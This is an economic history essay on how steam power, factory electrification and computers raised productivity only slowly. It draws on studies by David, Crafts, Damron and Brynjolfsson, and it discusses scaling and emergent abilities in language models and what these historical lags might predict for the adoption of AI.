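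Stationary engines took longer because water power was often cheaper. In a Lancashire textile mill, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* also finds that more efficient engines narrowed the cost gap with water by the 1840s. Steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain in 1830, but by 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much as water.

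The published version of Crafts's study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts the peak of steam's impact about a hundred years after Watt's invention. This is consistent with Crafts's newer estimates in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (2023), in which overall productivity growth also peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

Steam's contribution was modest even at its peak. From 1830 to 1910, it raised labor productivity by about 22% in total. Crafts didn't count every indirect benefit, such as the larger factories that better engines made possible or the specialization that followed from cheap shipping. He thinks most of these came after 1850, so including them would make steam's estimated effect larger but no earlier.

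A technology can add little to national growth and still upend particular industries. Field (1994) argues in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technology's fairly steady contribution to national growth hides abrupt changes within sectors. Friedrich Engels was describing a revolution in English society by 1845, when steam was adding only about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Kishtainy (2025) recounts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days for collapsing wages as power looms took over their trade.

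Ocean shipping is another example of a threshold. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) explains that a typical steamship burned five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and couldn't compete with sail on voyages to the Pacific, because coal would fill most of its cargo space. For example, a ship that could carry 2,500 tons and needed 1,000 horsepower for 30 days would burn about 1,600 tons of coal at that rate, leaving room for 900 tons of cargo. Halving the coal would leave room for 1,700 tons of cargo, nearly twice as much. In the 1860s the Liverpool shipowner Alfred Holt built steamers efficient enough to make such voyages profitable, and the Suez Canal shortened the route when it opened in 1869.

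### Recombinations that stayed small

Containers and steam engines are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often combinations of old parts become important. Most don't, and Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates.

The Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter launched in 2001, combined motors, batteries and gyroscopes that engineers already understood. Some of its backers expected it to change how cities were built, but the company had sold only about 140,000 when it stopped making them in 2020. The machine worked, but for most trips it offered little that walking, cycling or driving didn't.

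AT&T's Picturephone combined a telephone with a television. The company began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, attracted only a few hundred subscribers and withdrew it. Few people wanted a videophone when almost nobody they knew had one. Video calls became ordinary decades later, once people had fast internet connections and owned computers and phones with cameras.

A similar delay affected the compound steam engine, which passes steam through two cylinders in turn. Jonathan Hornblower patented one in 1781, but it used about as much coal as Watt's engine because steam pressures were too low for the second cylinder to save much fuel. Watt and his partner also used their own patent to obstruct it. Higher pressures made the design valuable in the mid-nineteenth century, and Holt used it in his ships.

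Some new combinations of old parts never become widely useful, and others do only after something else improves. The age of the parts doesn't explain either outcome. Two more useful questions are how much costly work the new combination affects and whether the other things it needs already exist.

### Technical jumps and social upheaval

Even if building a technology from old parts doesn't imply a small effect, a sudden technical advance might still be a good sign of a large one. Katja Grace's survey for AI Impacts helps to test this. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the project leaves out measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of any new brand would count as an infinite jump.

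The survey's ten largest jumps had very different consequences. Nuclear weapons, which multiplied the explosive power of bombs per pound, transformed war and diplomacy. Telegraph cables cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from days to minutes or hours, which changed how merchants and governments worked. But the list also includes the unprofitable ship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as any before it. A ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a record-high temperature in 1987 excited physicists but has had only specialized uses.

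Whether the shipping container was a discontinuity depends on what one measures. Its box, ship and crane were no great technical advance in 1956. But handling cargo took almost as much labor after the Second World War as it had at the start of the Victorian age, and output per hour of dock labor then rose about eighteenfold in roughly five years. By that measure, the container probably represents centuries of progress at the earlier rate, though we have no annual figures to calculate the jump from.

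So a technical jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for social upheaval. The survey doesn't show how often the two coincide, because it was a search for jumps, not a random sample of technologies.

AI Impacts also argues that the ease of copying software would not normally make advanced AI a sudden shock, because a new program replaces a slightly worse one that is already on many computers. This is persuasive for a better audio player, but less so when software takes on work that people previously had to hire someone to do or go without, because the program it replaces may have done something else entirely.

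### Old ingredients in language models

Large language models also have old parts. By 1951, Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could predict the next letter of English text. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the standard method of training neural networks, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used a neural network to predict words. Attention, which lets a model draw on the most relevant earlier words, appeared in translation systems in 2014. The chips used to train later models descended from ones designed for video games.

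The 2017 transformer was largely an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense. It kept the attention mechanism of earlier systems but dropped the part that read a sentence one word at a time. This let chips process all the words in a training text at once, which made much larger models practical.

Researchers then found that size brought predictable gains. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They found that

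*loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)*

when researchers divide the computing power well between a larger model and more training. Using ten times as much lowers the loss by only about 11%, but the pattern held over many such steps.

Scaling also changed how people could use the models. Earlier language systems usually needed separate training for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many tasks when given a few examples in its instructions. In Levinthal's terms, this made it much easier to move the technology into a new use. Marconi had to build new equipment to turn Hertz's experiment into a telegraph, while someone with access to a language model can try a new use just by typing a request, though most of these attempts may come to nothing.

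#### The dispute over emergent abilities

As language models got steadily better at predicting text, their skills sometimes improved abruptly. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion was almost always right. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

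Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made jumps appear in image-recognition models by using a stricter scoring rule.

This explained many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offered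 another explanation. The researchers trained small models that differed only in their random starting points, and on some tasks the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill, so a steady rise in that likelihood could look like a jump when researchers trained only one model of each size.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Partial-credit scores help researchers predict how the next model will perform, while all-or-nothing scores are often closer to what users need. Some practical skills have also proved predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

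Even when a skill improves sharply from one model size to another, how sudden the change seems depends partly on how often companies release models and how much the models change between releases. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced only 15 months earlier. If OpenAI had released ten models of intermediate size, users would have seen arithmetic improve in stages.

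Size and pretraining loss have since become poorer guides to what a model can do, because companies now also train models to reason through problems and let them use more computing power on each answer. Recent studies more often measure performance on realistic work, as Mertens and colleagues did. The gradual improvement they found is an average over thousands of tasks, so particular skills could still have improved abruptly at different times.

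## Why factory electrification took decades to pay off

American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. People who expect AI to change society slowly often cite this lag of nearly forty years. Its implications for AI depend on its cause. If manufacturers needed decades to learn how to use electric motors, companies might need decades to learn how to use AI. If they were mostly waiting for cheap power, the example is less relevant to a technology that anyone with an internet connection can already buy.

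The economic historian Paul David published the best-known account in 1990 and later developed it with Gavin Wright. David argued that a factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with an electric motor, and that the large gains came when manufacturers redesigned the factory.

### How motors changed the factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that all the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and that turning them could take between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

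Owners of the first electric factories replaced the engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside hardly changed.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 departments. Managers could now shut down one department while the others kept running, and could place departments at any angle to one another. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

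"Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. The switch wasn't obviously worthwhile, because unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. A motor shared by a group of machines only had to supply their average load, while an individual motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. The main benefits of unit drive came from a more flexible factory layout rather than from energy savings. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and with no shafts overhead they could use cranes to move heavy parts. After switching, the US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

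By 1901, some manufacturers were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same machines, workers and floor space. These reports probably overstate the typical gain, because engineers collected them at technical meetings where enthusiasts described their successes. But even a much smaller increase would have been worth more than all the coal a factory could save.

Unit drive also meant that walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so manufacturers could build light, single-story factories in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. David and Wright add that managers could rewire one department without stopping the rest of the plant.

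Factories didn't all go through these stages in order. Some built in the 1890s had group drive from the start, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending it for many purposes in 1926. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

### The surge of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures on factory power with the productivity series he took from the economist John Kendrick, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

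| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Until 1919 electricity spread quickly while productivity grew slowly. In the decade after 1919, according to David and Wright, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing jumped from under 1% a year to over 5%. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but it rose by about half in those ten years. This is what one would expect if factories were getting rid of shafts, using cheaper buildings and keeping their machines busier.

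The surge was unusually broad. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, and scattered growth with unrelated causes to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. David and Wright think growth in the 1920s was the yeast kind, and that electricity was a large part of it.

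Over the decade, total factor productivity rose about 76% in manufacturing, but only 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming.

It may seem odd that productivity surged after factories had already got half their power from electricity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that this is when a cost-saving technology should have its largest effect on growth. A simple version of the algebra shows why. Suppose a new method lowers costs by a fraction *d*, and factories use it for a share *s* of their output. Average cost is then *1 − d × s* times what it was under the old method, so

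*productivity growth = d × (yearly rise in s) / (1 − d × s)*

If *s*, the share of output made with the new method, follows a standard S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, because the same saving is a larger fraction of average costs once those costs have fallen. For a method that lowers costs by 20%, the peak comes when factories use it for about 53% of output.

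This explains why growth might be fastest in the middle of the process, but not why it was so fast. A method that cuts costs by 20% can raise productivity by only 25% in total, even if every factory adopts it, but manufacturing productivity rose three times as much in one decade.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

David and Wright give the cost of labor nearly as much weight as electricity in their explanation. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war interrupted this flow, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labor, and they became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. High investment also helped, because companies were building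 new factories that could use unit drive from the start. Henry Ford also let other manufacturers study his assembly line, and they copied it.

Britain provides a rough check on these explanations. By the late 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones did. Output per unit of capital also rose in every group of British manufacturing industries, and real wages jumped in both countries after the war. Yet total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. On a comparable measure, American growth rose from 0.7% to 5.3%. Electric motors and more expensive labor were therefore not enough to produce a surge as large as America's. David and Wright suggest that American companies also benefited from experienced managers and a growing supply of high school graduates, who could learn new routines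 easily. But Britain was losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, tried to measure electricity's share of productivity growth directly. They built new productivity estimates that covered more of the economy than Kendrick's and allowed for improvements in workers' education. They then added up the productivity gains from electrical equipment, including "spillovers", or benefits beyond what the equipment's owners earned from it. These gains made up 28% of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity during the 1920s.

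Bakker and colleagues also dispute the comparison with yeast. If electricity had been the common cause of growth, its contribution should have been fairly even across industries, but it varied more than the contribution from everything else. They conclude that many unrelated improvements happened at about the same time, which made mushroom-like growth look like yeast. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) goes further and rejects the idea that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity drove productivity growth between 1899 and 1941.

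The 28% is a rough estimate. Bakker and colleagues estimated spillovers by checking whether productivity grew faster in industries that installed more electric motors. This method misses any gain that all industries shared equally, and it could overstate electricity's contribution if industries that were already improving quickly bought more motors. Some gains are also hard to attribute to a single invention. Assembly lines don't strictly need electricity, but they work better when electric motors let managers put machines wherever they like. Other growth accounting studies attribute up to about half of the surge to electricity.

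Even by the higher estimate, other causes account for half of the 1920s productivity surge. It is therefore risky to treat the surge as the delayed result of electrification, or to expect a similar surge from AI after a similar wait.

### How soon individual factories gained

If reorganizing a factory takes decades, factories that got cheap electricity early should have gained little from it at first. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. The study relied on differences between industries and between counties. Some industries, such as steelmaking and flour milling, had used a lot of power before electricity and so had more to gain from it. Electricity was also cheaper in counties within about 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant, because sending it over long distances was expensive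 at first.

For each census year, they estimated an equation that amounts to

*productivity growth since 1890 = γ × (industry's energy intensity × county near hydropower) + industry effect + county effect*

The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry nationwide, such as a better furnace, and the county effect removes anything that helped all the industries in one county, such as a good harbor. The remaining effect, *γ*, shows whether industries that used a lot of power pulled further ahead of other industries in counties near hydropower than elsewhere.

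Cheap hydropower quickly raised productivity in industries that used a lot of power. The researchers compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. By 1900, being near hydropower had raised output per worker by 4% more in the first industry than in the second, and by 1920 the difference was about 11%. It stayed at about that level until 1940. But when the researchers ignored geography and compared industries across the whole country, no gain appeared until 1930. They think earlier studies found a long delay because those studies used national figures, which mixed the few factories that had cheap power with the many that didn't.

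Factories near hydropower also reorganized quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries in these areas had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity rather than the need to reorganize.

Their earliest result is the least certain. They located hydroelectric plants with a map from 1912, so some of the plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used a list of 44 stations operating in 1900, the estimates were noisier, though gains still appeared by 1920. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. They estimate that each additional 1% of electric horsepower relative to output went with 1.5% more output per worker. Taken literally, doubling a factory's electric power relative to output would nearly triple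 its workers' productivity. Hydropower probably helped these industries in other ways too, or the estimate is imprecise.

The method also can't detect delays that affected a whole industry at once. For example, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive by 1904, and Devine thinks that machines designed for it came into wide use only after the First World War. Factories next to dams had to wait for these machines too. Because the industry effect removes gains that reached every county at the same time, the study can show that the first benefits of electricity came quickly, but not that all of them did.

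Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, has better data on a narrower subject. He collected state records on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. He compared each mill's productivity before and after it electrified, using the other mills to control for industry-wide changes. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. The output records cover only 1912 to 1926, so these gains can't have taken decades to arrive.

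The mills also installed more horsepower and spindles per worker when they electrified, but this explains little of the gain. Total factor productivity, which accounts for the extra equipment, rose almost as much as output per worker. Damron thinks most of the improvement came from rearranging machines so that cotton moved through the mill more efficiently.

A comparison of fully and partly electrified mills supports this explanation. Mills that had switched entirely to electricity were about 11% more productive than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only about 3% more productive, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it doesn't follow the same mills over time, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely. However, mills that were already productive were no more likely than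 others to electrify later.

Some workers shared in the gains. When a mill electrified, its best-paid men earned about 4.5% more and its best-paid women about 3% more, but wages for its lowest-paid workers didn't change.

A 9% gain is valuable to a mill owner but far too small to explain the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. By the formula above, a saving of that size would have raised productivity by less than 3% over the decade, as electricity's share rose from 50% to 80%. Cotton mills may have gained less than other factories. Among 1,140 plants in other industries that Damron followed from 1915 to 1920, electrification raised output per worker by about 25%. But even a 25% gain would explain only a small part of the surge.

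So if electricity did cause a quarter or more of it, most of that contribution must have come from something other than factories adopting electricity for the first time. Factories that already had motors may have used them better, for instance by moving from group drive to unit drive, or all factories may have benefited from better machines. David's account would then be partly right, because electricity would have brought a moderate gain soon after a factory adopted it and a larger one that depended on years of further invention.

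### Why so many factories waited

Damron's results make the delay more puzzling, because many mills waited even though a mill could become 9% more productive within a few years. Historians have proposed three main reasons: manufacturers needed time to learn how to reorganize, they already owned working factories, and electricity was too expensive or unavailable.

#### The price and reach of power

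The timing of adoption fits electricity prices well. David reports that the real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At these rates, electricity became more than three-quarters cheaper between 1902 and 1920. Utilities were replacing steam engines with turbines, which were cheaper to build and worked best on a large scale, and were joining small local systems into regional networks. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

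A factory's location also mattered. In Damron's data on industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away. Between 30 and 70 kilometers, being closer made no difference. A manufacturer beyond the network's reach could generate electricity on site, but had to pay for the generating equipment.

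Yet price can't be the whole explanation, because energy was a small part of costs. If a mill spent 3% of its budget on energy and the price doubled, its costs would rise by only 3%, much less than the 9% it could gain by electrifying. In 1901 the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. Price must have mattered more in the power-intensive industries that Fiszbein and colleagues studied than in a typical factory.

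#### Factories that still worked

David and Wright put more weight on the buildings and machines that manufacturers already owned, which could delay the adoption of a better technology. Suppose an old steam mill costs 80 cents to run for each yard of cloth, while a new electric mill costs 70 cents to run, plus 20 cents to pay for the building and machines. Someone starting from nothing would choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost about as much to build and 10 cents a yard more to run. But the owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so replacing it would raise the cost from 80 cents a yard to 90. It makes sense for that owner to wait until the old mill wears out.

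The cotton mills largely fit this example. New mills took up electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 nearly all of them used it from the start. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not. Three of those had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Among the older mills, those with steam engines switched sooner than those with water wheels, which cost little to run once built. By 1929 North Carolina's young textile industry bought 77% of its power as electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older. Some of that gap could be due to Massachusetts mills that generated their own electricity.

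A lack of money may have added to the delay. Factories owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily, were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity in 1915 than those with a single owner. But the gap shrank to 3 points when Damron compared factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital. The data don't show whether large factories electrified because they could afford to or because they had more to gain.

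#### Time to learn

Leading engineers understood early what motors could do. At technical meetings between 1895 and 1904, they discussed most of the benefits that manufacturers later enjoyed, including clear space for cranes and the freedom to rearrange machines. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools. Ordinary manufacturers knew less, which may be why Detroit Edison offered in 1905 to lend them motors and do the engineering work for free.

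Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain didn't start building most of its national grid until 1929, but its factories caught up with American ones within about a decade. Japan passed through its steam age much faster than either country. David and Wright argue that these followers could copy a finished system without repeating the Americans' mistakes. This suggests that working out the system took time, although British factories also got cheap electricity from large power stations almost as soon as the grid arrived.

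The three reasons also reinforced one another. An owner could attach a motor to the shafts of almost any old mill, but a single-story layout usually required a new building, so the need to reorganize made old factories a bigger obstacle. Cheap power from utilities then made new factories worth building, and the investment boom of the 1920s provided the money.

The evidence best supports the view that electrification paid off slowly because power was expensive and existing factories lasted a long time. Reorganization seems to explain much of manufacturers' gains, but there is little sign that a factory with good access to electricity needed decades to reorganize. The redesign of machine tools is the strongest case for a long learning period, and neither of the newer studies could test it.

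### What each cause would predict for AI

David was wary of forecasting from his own analogy. He thought the history of the electric motor showed that it could be too early to give up on a new technology, but not that a surge had to follow or when one would. The causes of the delay are still worth knowing, because each would leave different signs in the data if it applied to AI.

If learning to reorganize is the main obstacle, companies that adopt AI should gain little for several years, even if they are new and can afford the best models. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures would be like a mill that attached a motor to its existing shafts. Some of the delay would be outside the company's control, because most business software is designed for a person to read the screen and click the buttons, much as early lathes were designed to be driven by a belt. Gains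 should come faster once a few companies find arrangements that others can copy.

If the main obstacle is what companies already own, new firms should pull ahead while established ones delay. The delay would probably be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because much of what AI needs is already in place and companies replace computers and renegotiate software contracts every few years, whereas a mill could last for decades. But some of what companies own lasts longer than a computer, such as databases that only a few employees understand. An industry would then change faster if new firms could easily take customers from established ones. An online retailer can grow quickly, but a new hospital needs buildings, licenses and patients' trust.

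If the delay came mainly from expensive or missing power, a lack of reliability is a closer equivalent in AI than a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage could raise prices or limit use, but a company in a small town can use the same model as one in New York. A model that makes mistakes 5% of the time is about as useful to a pharmacy that can't tolerate a 2% error rate as a power plant 100 kilometers away was to a mill in 1900. In that case, companies should gain soon after a model becomes good enough for their work, as in the threshold model of adoption, while national statistics barely change until it is good enough for many of them.

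National averages can't separate these possibilities, because all three predict slow growth at first. Fiszbein and colleagues found early gains only when they looked at places with the best access to electricity. An equivalent study of AI would look at work in which models are already reliable and follow the same companies before and after they adopt AI, as Damron did with mills. If the companies gained within a year or two, a long learning period would be an unlikely explanation for weak national figures. If they gained nothing for five years and then improved sharply, David's account would look much stronger.

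## Why computers took decades to show up in productivity

American companies began buying computers in the early 1950s and were spending billions of dollars on them by the 1980s, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. Robert Solow, the economist who devised growth accounting, wrote in a book review, *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

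Solow wrote the line as an aside about Stephen Cohen and John Zysman while reviewing their book on American manufacturing. Cohen and Zysman described programmable machines as a revolution but denied that they had to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out, because productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, including in Japan.

Economists call the puzzle the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than 40 years after the first commercial computers, but the boom lasted only about a decade. The table gives averages for US labor productivity that Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, published in 2017.

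| Period | Labor productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7% a year |
| 1974–94 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–15 | 1.3% |

The slowdown looked even worse at the time. Using data published in 1998, David estimated that labor productivity grew only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. Government statisticians later revised the figures upward, partly because in 1999 they began counting software as an investment rather than an everyday expense.

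### Few computers, by value

Computers may have done little for productivity because companies didn't own many of them. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, found that computers and their accessories made up only 2% of the value of American businesses' equipment and buildings in 1993. By the growth accounting identity, their contribution to growth between 1970 and 1992 was

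*0.6% of income × 27.6% growth a year ≈ 0.17 percentage points a year*

Oliner and Sichel's own figure, calculated year by year, is 0.16 points. All other capital contributed 1.0 points.

The stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by between 27% and 28% a year in both the 1970s and 1980–92. But its contribution to economic growth more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.21 percentage points, because computers' share of income rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. A technology that grows at a steady rate can therefore add more to economic growth as its share of the economy rises.

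Computers also went out of date quickly, losing about 24% of their value each year. A dollar's worth of computers had to earn about 37 cents a year to be as good an investment as other capital, which had to earn only 15 cents. Most of what computers produced went toward replacing them. After subtracting that cost, Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers added just 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

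They also tried more generous assumptions. If a dollar of computers earned 81 cents a year, the contribution in 1987–91 was still only 0.35 points. Adding software and the staff who ran the computers could roughly double the basic estimate. None of this came close to offsetting the productivity slowdown of about 1.5 points in the early 1970s.

David objected that the small share of computers doesn't explain why productivity growth collapsed. By a measure he had developed with Moses Abramovitz, total factor productivity growth fell from 1.45% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% in 1966–89. But the collapse could have had a separate cause, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, while computers were still too few to raise growth. David noted that fast innovation had coincided with slow growth in total factor productivity before, from the 1830s to the 1880s, when most of the growth in American labor productivity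 came from giving workers more equipment.

In 1994, Oliner and Sichel concluded that rapid growth in computer purchases probably wouldn't produce a big pickup in economic growth, because they expected computers' share of capital to stay small. Productivity growth picked up the following year. In 2000, they reported that business investment in computers, adjusted for prices, had more than quadrupled since 1995. Using much the same method as before, they attributed about two-thirds of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth to the use of information technology and to more efficient production of computers. A technology's small share of the economy can explain why its effect has been small so far, but it is a poor basis for a forecast if companies are buying the technology rapidly.

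### Output the statistics missed

Another explanation is that computers had raised productivity but statisticians hadn't noticed. Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution considered several versions of this idea when he assessed the competing explanations. Many of the computers had been bought by banks, insurers and other service companies, whose output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine lets customers withdraw money at midnight, but counting withdrawals doesn't measure that convenience.

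Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in growth only if it got worse. If the statistics always miss a tenth of output, the measured growth rate is still correct. The missing output must also go to consumers rather than other businesses. When a bank's new software helps a factory manage its money, any saving should eventually appear in the factory's figures, even if the bank's figures miss it.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) also suggests that people may have been counting new products when they should have considered growth rates. An economy with 100 products expands its range by 5% when it adds five, but one with 1,000 must add 50 to expand at the same rate. People can therefore see far more new products each year than their grandparents did, even if the economy grows no faster.

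### Companies that hadn't reorganized

David argued that companies, like the factories that adopted electric motors, had to change how they worked before computers could make them more productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, describe a maker of medical products that at first failed to do this. It installed flexible, computer-controlled machinery so that it could switch quickly between products. But its experienced workers had learned to be productive by not stopping machines to change products, and they ran the new machines the same way. The company eventually moved the equipment to a new site and staffed it with young workers who hadn't learned the old habits. It was so pleased with the results that it had the factory's windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

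Judging whether this was typical requires data on many companies. The estimate that a dollar of computers earned 81 cents a year came from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's comparison of 367 large US companies from 1987 to 1991. It had a wide margin of error, from about 40 cents to $1.20. In *Computers and Economic Growth* (1994), Brynjolfsson and Hitt warned that such comparisons can't easily establish cause and effect, since a company that is already doing well has more money to spend on computers. In *Information Technology as a Factor of Production* (1994), they allowed for lasting differences between companies and found that these could account for as much as half of the apparent benefit.

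Their best-known test looked at changes within companies over different lengths of time. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994. In simplified form, they estimated

*output growth over n years = bₙ × growth in computers over n years + contributions of labor and other capital*

If computers were like any other equipment, *bₙ* would be about equal to their share of a company's costs over any period. If that share were 1%, a company that increased its computers by 10% would produce about 0.1% more. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found roughly this result over one-year periods. Over five to seven years, the effect was up to five times as large, or up to 0.5% more output in this example. They concluded that companies were also making large, slow investments in things like new procedures, and that these took years to raise output.

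Errors in the data could produce some of the same pattern. If a company's records of its computers are a little wrong each year, the errors can obscure a one-year change but matter less over seven years. Longer periods also give good management more time to raise both output and spending on computers.

Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for the reorganization itself in a study published in 2002. They surveyed about 300 large US companies on how they organized work, including whether employees worked in self-managing teams and who decided how to do a task, and matched the answers to data on the companies' computers from 1987 to 1994. Companies with more computers tended to give employees more say and to hire more skilled ones, and computers were associated with larger gains in output at companies that had done both. In a related summary from 1998, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated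 that companies combining computers with decentralized work were about 5% more productive than companies that did neither. Companies that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

The survey recorded work practices only once, in the mid-1990s, so it doesn't show what happened when a particular company reorganized. Still, the three studies are reasonably consistent, and they suggest that the lag within a company was much shorter than the lag in the national figures. Companies were gaining from computers by the late 1980s, and the full benefit seems to have taken five to seven years rather than forty. The evidence from electrified factories is similar. Most of the national lag probably came from the time computers took to become cheap and useful enough for companies to buy them in large numbers.

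### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also distort the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology first makes measured productivity too low and later too high. Statisticians count a warehouse that a company builds as output. But if the company's employees spend the same amount of time working out a new way to take orders, statisticians usually count their hours and not what they produced.

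Consider a company with 100 workers, each of whom normally produces one unit of sales a year. Ten of them stop serving customers for two years to design an online ordering system, which mostly involves working out new procedures and training colleagues.

| Year | Serving customers | Building procedures | Sales | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
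| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

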